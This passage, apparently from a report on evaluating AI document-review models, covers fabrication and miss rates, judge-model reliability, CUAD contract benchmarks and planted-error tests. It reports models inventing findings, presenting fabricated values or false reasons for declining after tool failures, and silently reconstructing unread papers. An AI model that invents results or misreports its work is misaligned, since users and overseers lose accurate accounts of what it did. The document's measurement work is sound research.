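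Converting one rate into the other therefore requires knowing how long the documents are and how errors cluster. The two studies must also have counted the same kinds of error, but Fox and colleagues included omissions in their 31.3 percent, while the sentence rate covers only hallucinations. Comparing a fabrication rate per criterion with one per contract has the same problems.

### How much a clean result can rule out

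If a model fabricates nothing on 60 independent trap items, its true fabrication rate could still be about 5 percent. A model with a true rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of getting through *n* items without a fabrication. The 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which that chance is 5 percent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 60 items, this is 4.9 percent. For larger tests, 3/*n* is a good approximation, so a limit of 1 percent requires about 300 items.

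When there are some fabrications, a Wilson interval gives a reasonable range for the true rate. If *r* is the observed rate and *z* is 1.96, the 95 percent interval is

[*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

Three fabrications in 60 items give an observed rate of 5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.7 to 13.7 percent. A second model with no fabrications on 60 items might therefore be no better than the first.

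These formulas assume that the items are independent, which isn't true of several criteria applied to one document. A model that misreads a policy's definition of "customer" may get every criterion about customers wrong. A badly scanned page or a confusing numbering system can also cause several errors at once. In the newsroom test, the 36 errors came from 12 responses. In the scribe study, all 18 errors that assigned an illness to the wrong relative came from a single consultation.

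If each document supplies *k* items, and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same document, *n* items carry about as much information as

*n* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones. With 60 items from six policies and a correlation of 0.3, that is about 16 items, and a result with no fabrications allows a true rate of 17 percent rather than 5. A run without fabrications gives no information about *ρ*, so the builder has to assume a value or estimate it from other models' errors. Using 60 different policies with one trap each avoids the problem.

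When a test does produce errors, analysts usually resample whole documents. They draw documents at random with replacement, recalculate the rate, repeat this thousands of times and report the range containing the middle 95 percent of the results. Fox and colleagues did this with consultations and obtained an interval of 27.0 to 35.6 percent, only slightly wider than the 27.6 to 35.3 percent they got by treating notes as independent. The method fails when there are no fabrications, because every resample also has a rate of zero.

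### How the judge's instructions change the count

Checking by hand whether a source supports a claim is slow, so many benchmarks use a judge model. In the medical guideline test, the judge agreed with two human annotators on 70 cases about as well as they agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa was 0.86 and 0.81 between the judge and each annotator, and 0.85 between the annotators. However, both annotators had co-written the paper, and agreement between the judge and another judge model was only 0.65.

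The scribe study is stronger evidence of how much a judge can affect a result. Fox and colleagues put 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and had Claude Opus 5 search the 565 resulting notes for errors. It proposed 13,678 errors, of which 5,898 passed a filter for importance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then tried to refute each of these, and a third model settled disagreements. After this step, 618 errors remained.

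They then had Claude Opus 5 review 1,295 of the candidates again, with the same evidence and settings but a lenient instruction. It told the model to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, whereas the strict instruction had told it to reject any candidate it could defensibly reject.

| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
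| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models and a tiebreak, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The lenient review upheld all 134 candidates that the strict panel had upheld, plus 889 more. Neither count is simply correct. Two clinicians upheld 32 of 33 errors that the strict panel had accepted, but they also judged all 13 of the rejected candidates they saw to be genuine errors. Those 13 weren't typical rejections, because the panel had rated them as important. People asked to check suspected errors may also be inclined to confirm them.

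The strict panel upheld 32.2 percent of the candidates about wrong doses or measurements, but only 4.5 percent of those about plans or possibilities recorded as done or definite. A strict judge of citations would probably also catch a wrong number of hours more often than a finding that changes "aims to notify" to "notifies". A benchmark that uses a judge should therefore publish the judge's exact instructions and keep them the same for every model it compares.

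### Testing the judge

Judges need control items for the same reason that reviewing models do. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, built them for one kind of false citation, in which an answer cites a document that has since been replaced. For each of 48 replaced internet standards, they wrote one wrong answer, which cited the replaced standard, and three correct ones. One correct answer cited the successor, another cited the replaced standard as of a date before its replacement, and the third cited a different old standard that had been updated but not replaced.

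In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B, used as the judge, caught 42 of the 48 citations to replaced standards. It also objected to 43 of the 48 controls, which were correct citations from before the replacement. The controls showed that it was flagging old documents without comparing dates. Two worked examples in the prompt reduced those false alarms to five.

A simple formula shows why false alarms matter so much. If a judge flags a share *a* of false citations and a share *b* of good ones, and the true share of false citations is *s*, the judge will report

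*as* + *b*(1 − *s*).

With Qwen's two rates, the reported share of false citations would be about 89 percent whether the true share was 5 or 50 percent. Even a much better judge can overstate the share when false citations are rare. If it catches 90 percent of false citations and wrongly flags 5 percent of good ones, it will report 6.7 percent when the true share is 2 percent.

Shah and colleagues also gave the judges a record of which standards had been replaced, after removing half of the replacements. These gaps affected 24 wrong citations, and the table shows how many of them each judge caught.

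| Judge | Titles, dates and abstracts only | With the incomplete record | With the record and a warning that it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The judges had the same two abstracts in every case, so the record led them to overlook evidence they could otherwise use. The effect remained when the record contained only the true statement that no replacement was recorded. Adding the warning to the incomplete record increased the number of merely updated standards that GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged from zero to eight, out of 48.

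An answer key could have the same effect on a judge of citations. If the key wrongly records a customer deadline as absent, a judge that sees the entry may reject a good citation it would have accepted from the text alone. This is an inference from a test on technical standards. The builder can easily guard against the risk by showing the judge only the criterion, the finding and the cited passage, then comparing its decision with the key.

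The judge should also give a reason for each decision. With both abstracts and no record, Gemini objected to 22 of the 48 answers that correctly cited the successor, but none of the objections was that the document had been replaced. Counting every objection would have made Gemini look far less reliable at the task than it was.

A matched pair for document review could cite the sentence about regulators for two claims, one about a regulator deadline and one about a customer deadline. A judge that accepts both citations is matching by topic, and one that rejects both is too strict.

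### Using the string check as a filter

The existence and location checks don't need an answer key, so a company can run them on every review before anyone reads the findings. For example, if OpenNovelty flags an earlier paper as undermining a claim of novelty but can't find the supporting quotation, it automatically removes the flag.

Withdrawing a finding because its quotation failed the check can create a miss. On Mistral Small's veterinary answers, a filter that required an exact match on the cited lines would have removed 58.5 percent of the excerpts, and about three-quarters of those were not fabrications. In a document review, changing each failed finding to "not in the document" would hide some clauses that the model had found but quoted inaccurately. It is safer to ask the model for an exact quotation, and to send the finding to a person if the second attempt also fails.

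Findings that pass the filter can still be wrong. The quotation may be about regulators, or it may leave out an exception in the next sentence. Ellipses can also join unrelated text. Suppose a policy reads "The supplier will notify regulators of a breach. It will send affected customers a summary within 30 days of closing the incident." The quotation "The supplier will notify … affected customers … within 30 days" passes the ellipsis rule, because each piece is long enough and appears in order, but the policy sets no such deadline for telling customers about a breach. The filter also cannot catch clauses that the model wrongly reported as absent, since those findings have no quotation to check.

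As models copy text more accurately, the filter removes fewer quotations. It would have removed none of Claude Opus 5's quotations from the medical guidelines, although most of them did not fully support their claims. A company could make the remaining errors easier to notice by showing each quotation within its full section, next to the criterion, so that the reader sees the word "regulators" without opening the file.

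## What accuracy scores leave out

Suppose two models review documents against 100 criteria, and the documents contain relevant content for 80 of them. Model A finds the content for 76 of the 80 and fabricates findings for 8 of the other 20. Model B finds it for 69 and fabricates one finding. Both models give 88 correct verdicts, so both are 88 percent accurate, but Model A's fabrication rate on the 20 criteria without relevant content is 40 percent and Model B's is 5 percent.

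A model can fabricate content only where the content is absent, which is the case for only 20 of the criteria, so Model A's high fabrication rate lowers its accuracy by just eight points. The table shows how both models' scores change with the share of absent content if their error rates stay the same.

| Share of criteria with absent content | Model A's accuracy | Model B's accuracy | Accuracy of a program that always abstains |
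|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93.3% | 86.7% | 5% |
| 20% | 88.0% | 88.0% | 20% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 90.6% | 50% |
| 70% | 70.5% | 92.4% | 70% |

A benchmark builder can change which model scores highest by changing the number of absent items. When 70 percent of the items are absent, Model A barely beats a program that never opens the documents. The share is about the same in the test portion of CUAD, the contract collection used in several of these benchmarks.

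### Present and absent clauses in CUAD

*CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) uses 510 contracts from public filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Law students with 70 to 100 hours of training marked 13,101 passages relevant to 41 types of clause, and three more annotators verified each label. These contracts are more complicated and more heavily negotiated than most, so a company's own contracts may have a different share of absent clauses.

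Hendrycks and colleagues used precision and recall rather than relying on accuracy because the passages for any one type of clause make up only about 0.25 percent of a contract on average. Precision is the share of a model's selected passages that match an annotation, and recall is the share of annotated passages that the model finds. A model that always abstains has a recall of zero. But precision doesn't distinguish between selecting a passage for a clause the contract lacks and selecting the wrong passage for a clause it has.

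Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, counted these errors separately for a CUAD-trained version of RoBERTa, an older language model. RoBERTa only selects passages from the contract, so it can give an unsupported citation but can't invent a passage. The 102 test contracts produced 4,182 questions, one for each clause type in each contract, and 2,938 of them had no annotated answer. The model selected at least one passage for 45.4 percent of those questions. These passages made up 64 percent of everything it returned.

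Tekin set the model's thresholds to find 90 percent of annotated passages in a separate group of contracts. Stricter thresholds would have produced fewer false selections and more misses, so the 45.4 percent partly reflects that choice.

A model can have a fabrication rate of 0 percent simply because it returns nothing. This happened with source code escrow clauses, which require a supplier to deposit its code with a third party. The contracts used to set the thresholds had no examples of this clause, so the model returned nothing for it in any test contract. It therefore fabricated nothing, but it missed all five passages in the only test contract that had the clause.

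CUAD's test set is also too small to give reliable rates for most types of clause. Only nine of the 41 types appear in at least 30 contracts and are absent from at least 30 others. A model can't fabricate the clause naming the parties, because every test contract has one. There are also no price restrictions for a model to miss. For governing law, Tekin's model made no false selections in the 19 contracts without the clause, but a true rate of up to about 17 percent is compatible with that result.

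### Four models on 510 contracts

*LegalHalluLens* used all 510 contracts and newer models. Yadav and Gurugubelli ran each of four models three times on every contract. Some runs failed, which left 249,252 verdicts. They call the fabrication rate "false acceptance" and the miss rate "false rejection". The last column of the table is calculated from these two rates.

| Model | Accuracy | Fabrication rate | Miss rate | Accuracy if 80% of clauses were present |
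|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0% | 7.7% | 18.0% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.3% | 11.8% | 11.6% | 88.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.5% | 13.4% | 10.8% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 19.1% | 4.5% | 92.6% |

The reported rates imply that about 32 percent of the clauses were present. If 80 percent were present and each model kept the same error rates, the models' ranking would reverse, although GPT-5.2 and Qwen would be almost tied. Gemini would overtake Llama once about 46 percent of the clauses were present.

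The models may differ less in skill than either ranking suggests. To give present and absent clauses equal weight, we can average the share of present clauses that a model finds and the share of absent clauses that it correctly reports as absent. All four models score between 87 and 88.5 percent on this measure. They are about equally good at telling whether a clause is present, but Gemini more readily claims that one is, and Llama more readily abstains.

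Llama ranked first in large part because many clauses were absent from the contracts. It missed more than half of the numeric clauses, such as liability caps, that were present. A judge model accepted its extracted text for only 12.1 percent of all the numeric clauses present.

### Near misses in ordinary contracts

These contracts can contain near misses even though nobody altered them to mislead a model. The prompt in *LegalHalluLens* includes warnings about some of them in its notes on the five numeric clause types.

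| Clause sought | Near miss described in the prompt | Reason it does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on liability | A clause that excludes certain types of damages | It sets no maximum amount |
| Liquidated damages, a sum agreed in advance for a breach | A clause that excludes liability for liquidated damages | It says the opposite |
| Minimum commitment | A fixed recurring fee | It usually sets no minimum quantity |
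| Volume restriction | A minimum purchase quota | It sets a lower limit on use, not an upper one |
| Price restriction | A maximum payment | It limits what a party pays, not how it sets prices |

A clause that says "no liability for liquidated damages" would make a good trap item for a model looking for a liquidated damages clause. A search for the clause's name would find it, so the model has to notice the "no". The study doesn't report how many fabrications came from such near misses, so it can't show how often they mislead a model.

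Some of the notes may cause errors because they don't quite match CUAD's definitions. CUAD counts a time limit on bringing claims as a cap on liability. The prompt repeats that definition but adds that a cap needs an explicit maximum amount or formula. A model that followed the note would leave out a two-year limit on claims, and the benchmark would record a miss.

In CUAD, a minimum commitment is an amount that one party must buy, but the note also includes performance minimums. If a contract requires a distributor to visit 50 shops a month, a model could follow the note, report a minimum commitment and have its answer scored as a fabrication. Running the same models without the notes would show how much the notes affect the results.

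### The content errors behind a correct verdict

To produce a good finding, a model must correctly mark a clause as "present" and also extract the right text. Yadav and Gurugubelli used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge to compare the extracted text with CUAD's annotations. Depending on the model tested, the judge rejected the text for 50.9 to 56.5 percent of correctly detected clauses. The rates varied widely by type of claim.

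| Type of claim | Examples | Share rejected, across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric | Liability caps, minimum purchases | 66.8–74.3% |
| Obligation or entitlement | Exclusivity, audit rights | 64.8–73.6% |
| Factual | Contract name, parties, governing law | 36.0–46.9% |
| Temporal | Expiry dates, renewal terms | 29.0–35.1% |

For every model, the error rate was 38 to 41 percentage points higher on the worst type than on the best. Yadav and Gurugubelli argue that an average of about 52 percent hides the worst errors, which occur in the clauses that determine how much a party owes. They suggest that models replace a contract's figures with common ones from their training data, such as a $5 million liability cap.

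The order of the types is consistent, but the 52 percent is doubtful because the judge was given only the model's text and the annotators' text, not the contracts. Its instructions were to reject any difference in numbers, dates or exceptions. The rate therefore measures disagreement with the annotations, and some of that disagreement may not be error.

Suppose the annotators marked "Supplier's total liability shall not exceed the fees paid in the preceding year", and a model copied that sentence along with the words that follow in the contract, "except for breach of confidentiality". The judge would have to reject this answer, since the annotation has no exception. Hendrycks and colleagues' original rule would accept it. That rule divides the number of different words the two texts share by the number of different words in both together, which here gives 12/17, or 0.71, and accepts any result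 of at least 0.5.

Some good answers probably do lose marks. *Extracting Norms from Contracts Via ChatGPT* (2024) reports that some CUAD annotations leave out context that would help to answer the question. *LegalHalluLens* prompted models to copy every exception and cross-reference, so a model that followed its instructions well could lose marks for including text that the annotations omit.

The results for factual claims suggest that scores depend heavily on how much text a model copies. The judge rejected 44.3 percent of GPT-5.2's factual claims, which cover only the contract's name, parties and governing law. In another benchmark on the same collection, GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller model, scored close to 0.9 out of 1 or higher on parties and governing law, under a rule that accepted any answer containing the whole annotated passage. The prompts also differed, but GPT-5.2 is unlikely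 to have misread the names in so many contracts. It more likely copied a longer or shorter passage than the annotators marked.

Yadav and Gurugubelli acknowledge that nobody has checked the judge's decisions against the contracts. The study of medical notes showed how much a judge's instructions can change its decisions, so the true rate here could be far below 52 percent. Lawyers could estimate it by reading a few hundred rejected extractions next to the full contracts. The fabrication and miss rates depend only on whether the annotators found every clause, not on this judge.

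### The direction of the errors

GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 32B have nearly identical content-error rates, 51.8 and 52.1 percent, but they tend to make opposite errors. Yadav and Gurugubelli measure this with the Risk Direction Index:

(*E* − *M*) / 100,

where *E* is the percentage of rejected extractions that add a condition and *M* is the percentage that leave one out. GPT-5.2 added a condition in 21.0 percent of its rejected extractions and left one out in about 5 percent, for an index of +0.161. Qwen left one out in 23.7 percent and added one in about 3.5 percent, for an index of −0.202. Llama scored −0.190 and Gemini −0.024.

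The index covers only clauses that the contract contains, so a positive index doesn't mean that a model fabricates more clauses. GPT-5.2, for example, has the highest index but a lower fabrication rate than Gemini or Qwen. A model that added and omitted conditions equally often would score zero, however often it did both. And since the judge couldn't see the contract, some of GPT-5.2's added conditions may be real exceptions that the annotators didn't mark.

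Yadav and Gurugubelli consider a positive index safer where missing an obligation has serious consequences, because reviewers can see an added condition and reject it. This assumes that reviewers compare findings with the contract, but evidence from related tasks suggests that many don't.

### Using several copies of a model to check findings

Yadav and Gurugubelli also tested a way to reduce these errors, in which several copies of a small model, Gemma 4 26B, debate each finding. One copy, the Skeptic, asks questions chosen for the type of claim, such as whether a number appears word for word in the contract. Another defends the finding with quotations, a third searches the contract independently, and a fourth decides. Other copies break deadlocks or extract the clause again if the first attempt found the wrong one. The system can add a clause only if both the independent search and the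 debate support it, and it can't delete a clause that the search confirmed.

On 120 contracts, fabricated detections fell by 45 percent, from 524 to 287, but accuracy rose by only 5.2 percentage points, from 84.5 to 89.7 percent. The fabrication rate fell from 15.4 to 8.4 percent and the miss rate from 15.8 to 14.4 percent, so the system didn't improve merely by abstaining more.

The experiment had one run and no comparison with an ordinary debate, so it doesn't show whether the specially chosen questions helped. Yadav and Gurugubelli point out that fabrication rates fell most for obligations (8.2 percentage points) and factual claims (5.8 points), as they had predicted. The drop for factual claims is weak evidence. In the test contracts that Tekin examined, governing law was the only factual clause ever missing, and 19 of 102 contracts lacked it. If the 120 contracts were similar, about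 22 lacked the clause, and a drop of 5.8 points would be one or two of those.

The number of rejected extractions barely changed, from 642 to 641. Yadav and Gurugubelli attribute this to mistaken expectations that all the copies share from training. But if many of those extractions were faithful to the contract and only differed from the annotations, the debate would have had nothing to correct in them.

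### Scores that reward claiming too much

Accuracy on CUAD favours abstention, but some other scores favour answering. In *ContractEval*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on CUAD's test contracts and told them to reply "no related clause" when a clause was absent. They reported how often models gave this reply wrongly (the miss rate), but not how often models claimed an absent clause was present.

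The missing rate can be worked out from two scores that they did report, F1 and F2. Both combine precision and recall, but F2 gives more weight to recall, so the pair of scores determines both quantities. If *R* is the share of present clauses whose annotated text the model fully covers, then

*R* = 3 / (5/F2 − 2/F1),

and the number of false claims per present clause is

2*R*/F1 − *R* − 1.

GPT-4.1's F1 of 0.641 and F2 of 0.672 give a recall of 0.69 and 0.47 false claims per present clause. Since 30 percent of the clauses were present and 70 percent absent, the fabrication rate is about 20 percent of absent clauses (0.47 × 30/70). This assumes that both scores pool all clause types.

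| Model | F1 | Miss rate | Calculated fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.644 | 7.2% | about 21% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.641 | 7.1% | about 20% |
| Qwen3 8B, without reasoning | 0.530 | 24.8% | about 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.523 | 2.5% | about 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.497 | 1.1% | about 49% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.188 | 0.0% | about 85% |

The models with the lowest miss rates have the highest fabrication rates. Liu and colleagues call Gemma 3 4B's miss rate of zero impressive for a small model, but Gemma achieved it by almost never abstaining. They also suggest that the higher miss rates of open models could reflect "laziness" or low confidence, but Qwen3 8B's tendency to abstain also kept its fabrications rare. By the calculated rates, Qwen3 8B gave the right verdict 88 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for GPT-4.1, which had a much better F1.

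F1 and F2 give no credit for correct abstentions, so a program that always abstained would score zero. A program that answered every question by copying out the whole contract would score about 0.46 on F1, more than several of the real models, and about 0.68 on F2, level with the best of them. It would score this well because its answers would always include the annotated passage. It would do badly on Liu and colleagues' separate measure of word overlap, because almost all the text in its answers would be irrelevant.

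All of these models date from around mid-2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The trade-off would also affect these scores for newer models.

### Right answers with wrong citations

Accuracy scores also leave out whether a correct answer has a good citation. *CiteVQA* measures this with a joint score. To pass, a response must score at least 4 out of 5 from a judge model for its answer. It must also either score a 4 for its citations or mark regions that match at least 60 percent of the crucial evidence. Ma and colleagues identified that evidence by masking one part of a document at a time and checking whether a model could still answer.

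| Model | Answer score | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5 | 65.4 |

The first three models' answer scores are within 1.2 points of each other, but their joint scores range from 17.5 to 76.0. A company would pick GPT-5.4 based on answer scores alone, but Gemini 3.1 Pro if it needed reliable citations.

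One question asked for the hourly rates that would apply if the parties extended a contract. GPT-5.4 gave the right rates for all five optional years, starting at $170 for the technical lead, but cited a different price table, which listed $145 for the first year. A reader who checked the citation might conclude that the correct answer was wrong.

Part of the gap comes from *CiteVQA*'s citation format. Models have to give the coordinates of a box on the page, which many do badly. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, let six open models quote their evidence instead, and used a search program to match each quotation to a region of the page. On 719 of the questions, the share of correct answers that lacked a good citation fell from 82–97 percent to 39–65 percent. For Qwen3.5-27B it fell from 82.1 to 40.5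 percent, while the quality of its answers barely changed.

Quotations therefore suit document review better than page coordinates, but even with quotations these models often cited the wrong evidence. The search program may have added errors. It may also have hidden some, because it matched every quotation to a region, even quotations the model had made up. The experiment did not include GPT-5.4 or Gemini, so it doesn't show how much their joint scores would improve.

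Image resolution also affects citations more than answers. When Ma and colleagues halved the number of pixels per page, Qwen3-VL-235B's joint score fell from 22.5 to 11.8, while its answer score fell only from 72.3 to 66.8. Most of the open models received reduced images and the GPT models received full-size ones, so differences between the two groups partly reflect image resolution.

*DocAttriBench* (De Grandis, 2026) found a similar gap on a much larger collection of 296,000 questions. Larger models generally answered more accurately, but even the strongest often failed to locate the supporting part of the document.

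Every question in *CiteVQA* has an answer in the documents. The benchmark can show that a model cites the wrong price table, but not whether the model would make up a rate for a contract that had none. A test of document review needs both answerable and unanswerable questions.

### What accuracy measures better

Accuracy is the right summary when a benchmark uses ordinary documents with a realistic share of absent content and wrong verdicts are all about equally harmful. It gives the share of findings someone will have to correct, which a set of trap items can't measure.

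Accuracy tests also cover failures unrelated to absent content, such as misreading a table or making a calculation error. A model that always abstained when the content was absent could still report a 48-hour deadline as 24 hours. These tests often need only a short correct answer for each question, so a builder can write many more questions than if each one needed a verified citation.

### The cost of abstaining too often

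In the opening example, Model B reports 30 items as absent, and 11 of those reports are wrong. Model A reports 16 as absent, and 4 are wrong. Model B gives the reader fewer bad citations because it reports absence more often, but checking each report means searching the whole document, so the reader has about twice as many slow searches to do.

Few people will do those searches, and sometimes nobody else will notice the mistake. Liu and colleagues describe a technology company that has its lawyers review a video game company's contracts before buying it. The model might miss a clause that lets a major customer end its contract if the video game company is sold. The seller has little reason to point out the clause, and the buyer may learn of it only when the customer leaves.

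GPT-4o had the same problem on *RefusalBench*. A low fabrication rate should therefore never appear without the miss rate beside it.

### Reporting both kinds of result

A benchmark can include two trivial programs in its results, one that always abstains and one that always claims the content is present. The last column of this table averages the share of present content found and the share of absent content reported as absent.

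| | Content found | Fabrication rate | Accuracy | Average of the two success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 40% | 88% | 77.5% |
| Model B | 86% | 5% | 88% | 90.6% |
| Always abstains | 0% | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| Always claims presence | 100% | 100% | 80% | 50% |

The average of the accuracy rates for present and absent items doesn't depend on how many absent items the test contains, and a program that gives the same answer for every item can't score above 50 percent. The average still treats the two kinds of error as equally serious, so reports should include the separate rates with it.

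A benchmark can use a stricter score if it has two matched copies of each document, a control that contains the content and a trap that doesn't. A model passes a pair only if it finds the content in the control, with a supporting citation, and abstains on the trap. A program that always abstains would therefore score zero, as would one that always reports a finding. The benchmark should also limit the length of citations, or a model could pass the control by quoting half the document.

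The comparison is even clearer if the models have similar miss rates. A tester could adjust Tekin's thresholds until two models found the same share of clauses, and the one with fewer fabrications would then be better at telling present clauses from absent ones. Many language models don't supply a usable confidence score, but a tester can run each model with a cautious prompt and a less cautious one, then compare the miss and fabrication rates from each run.

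Separate counts also let a company weight each type of error by how harmful it is to that company. Per 100 criteria, Model A makes 8 fabrications and 4 misses, and Model B makes 1 fabrication and 11 misses. If a fabrication is five times as harmful as a miss, Model B is the better choice, with a weighted total of 16 compared with 44 for Model A. If a miss is five times as harmful as a fabrication, Model A is better, with a total of 28 compared with 56 for Model B.

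## Invented findings in long documents and large batches

People also ask reviewing models to find mistakes in a document, such as every contradiction in the second supplier's incident-response policy. If Section 5.2 sets a 48-hour deadline for notifying customers and Annex B sets a 72-hour one, the model should report the conflict. If both set 48 hours, a reported conflict is a fabricated finding. This task is harder to score than checking a document against a list of criteria, because the model can report any number of findings and nobody can list in advance every defect it might invent.

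### How planted-error tests work

Benchmark builders usually plant errors in a finished document and record each change. The model receives the altered document and returns a list of errors. A program or a judge model compares the list with the record to calculate recall (the share of planted errors found) and precision (the share of reports that are correct).

Planting good errors takes work. For *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, Lovering, Ebner and colleagues (2025) had financial experts write the errors, and each one took an average of two hours to create, label and review. Language models work faster but produce many unusable errors. In one test on papers from outside machine learning, *FLAWS* (2025) kept 7 percent of the errors that GPT-5 inserted and 32 percent of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

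A planted error can also cause others. If a benchmark builder changes one total in a financial table, three sentences elsewhere may become wrong. A model that reports one of those sentences is right, but its finding may not match the record of planted errors. For *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), which covers financial documents, GPT-4o checked whether each planted error suited its context, and five experts then removed errors that might create unintended ones.

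Errors can also be too easy to catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, discarded a first set of errors in psychology papers because the models caught nearly all of them. The final set of 100 errors includes deletions, such as removing a sentence that explained how the researchers calculated their main measure. GPT-5.5 caught 71, the most of any single system. All seven errors that every system missed were deletions.

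### From 18 of 30 errors to 4 of 144

Parekh and colleagues planted errors in 150 published papers on supply chains and medicine. They added a misspelling ("efficency"), a reversed claim ("robust" became "fragile") and an absurd phrase ("supply chain" became "dolphin choir") to each paper. In September 2026 they reported how many of these errors Gemini 3.0 Pro found in 60 of the papers.

| Test | Papers | Batches | Errors found | 95% interval |
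|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single paper | 2 | One paper at a time | 3 of 6 | 19–81% |
| Small batch | 10 | One of 7 papers, one of 3 | 18 of 30 | 42–75% |
| Large batch | 48 | Six of 8 papers | 4 of 144 | 1–7% |

The model found all three errors in one of the single papers and none in the other. It found 15 of 21 errors in the batch of seven and 3 of 9 in the batch of three. It made no correct findings in four of the six large batches and two in each of the others.

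The model's output never indicated that it had failed to process the large batches. It reported phrases such as "quantum-powered toaster", "flying pancake" and "pogo stick equation", none of which appear in the papers. In a paper that contained "volcano dance", it reported "disco dance" in the right place. Parekh and colleagues suggest that it had processed part of the text and reconstructed the rest. The partial match could also be a coincidence, since the model's other inventions included a "disco-dancing warehouse".

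The paper gives examples of invented findings but no total, so it doesn't establish a fabrication rate. The model also never had the chance to correctly report that a paper had no errors, because every paper it reviewed contained planted ones.

In the single papers and small batches, the model found 9 of 12 absurd phrases, 6 of 12 misspellings and 6 of 12 reversed claims. Parekh and colleagues conclude that models most often miss the plausible errors, but differences this small could easily be due to chance. "Dolphin choir" also accounted for 37 of the 60 absurd phrases, so a model that noticed it in one paper could look for it in the next.

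The experiment used the free version of one model and ran each test once. The intervals in the table treat every error as independent, although errors in the same batch tended to be found or missed together. Both small batches did better than all six large ones. If each batch counts as one observation, this would happen by chance one time in 28. The drop in larger batches is probably real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the paper's calculation implies, which puts the chance below one in 10^17.

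### Overload or failed access

Parekh and colleagues attribute the drop in detection to scale, describing detection as workable for 1 to 10 documents and failing at 48. But no batch contained 48 documents. The largest "small" batch had seven papers and the "large" ones had eight, and one more paper seems unlikely to explain why the share of errors found fell from 71 percent to 3 percent.

Models get worse when they handle many items at once. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave 16 models up to 2,000 short items, such as film reviews, and asked for a total, such as the number of positive ones. They used only items that every model had judged correctly when shown alone. Success fell slightly at about 20 to 100 items and collapsed at larger numbers. The number of items had a stronger effect than the length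 of the text.

Part of that fall comes from the scoring, because one wrong item can make a total wrong. A model that gets 99 percent of items right would get all 100 items in a batch right only 37 percent of the time. Checking a research paper is much harder than classifying a review, so the results can't show how many papers a model can handle. They do suggest that any decline in accuracy as batches grow should be gradual at first.

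The other explanation is that the model never received the papers. Parekh and colleagues gave the model web addresses and left it to fetch the documents. If the fetches failed in the large batches, the model was asked for a table of errors but had no papers to read. They call this the main weakness of their design and say that either cause would produce the results they saw.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested what a model does when it can't get the information it needs. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to use a software tool to look up facts such as an account balance, but the tool always returned something unusable. The team counted an answer as dishonest if the model invented a value, presented an unusable value from the tool as the answer, or gave a false reason for declining. The table shows some of the results for their main prompt. The first row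 covers 172 questions and each of the others covers 86.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| A report of a server error or timeout | 0% |
| "Success", with the value cut off | 3.5% |
| "Success", with no data | 8.1% |
| "Success", with unreadable text in place of the value | 23.3% |
| "Success", with "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3% |

The model was honest about failures that the tool reported but less reliable when it had to notice them itself, so silent fetch failures are a plausible cause of the invented squirrels and toasters. But a failed download is probably most like the missing or cut-off data, where the rates were low. The highest rate may also include many answers that only repeated "[REDACTED]". A request for a list of errors may put more pressure on a model than a question about one balance, but the experiment didn't test that.

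### An experiment to separate the causes

Parekh and colleagues propose keeping the batch size fixed and changing only whether the model receives links or the papers' text. Varying both batch size and input type would show whether each can cause invented findings on its own.

| Papers | How the model receives them | Inventions if overload is the cause | Inventions if failed access is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
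| 1 | Text in the prompt | Few | Few |
| 8 | Text in the prompt | Many | Few |
| 8 | Links that work | Many | Few |
| 1 | A link that returns an empty page | Few | Many |

If the conditions in the second and fourth rows both produced many invented findings, both causes would be contributing. The tester should use the same papers throughout, run each condition several times in new conversations, and add a true batch of 48. Some papers should have no planted errors.

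The tester also needs to know what reached the model. They can log every download, or put a different random code at the end of each paper and ask the model to repeat it. A missing or invented code would suggest that the model didn't receive the whole paper. A correct code would show only that the end arrived, so adding a few codes in the middle would help.

### Longer documents

FIND, a benchmark from Lovering and colleagues, includes the document in the prompt, which avoids the problem of failed downloads. It has 375 test documents, mostly financial and economic, each with one planted inconsistency. In one example, the text gives a town's available cash as $32,813,163 and a table gives $38,813,163. The model must list every inconsistency it finds, quote the conflicting passages and explain the conflict. A judge model, GPT-4.1, decides whether any item on the list matches the planted inconsistency.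 The judge agreed closely with human graders on 200 responses, with a kappa of 0.96.

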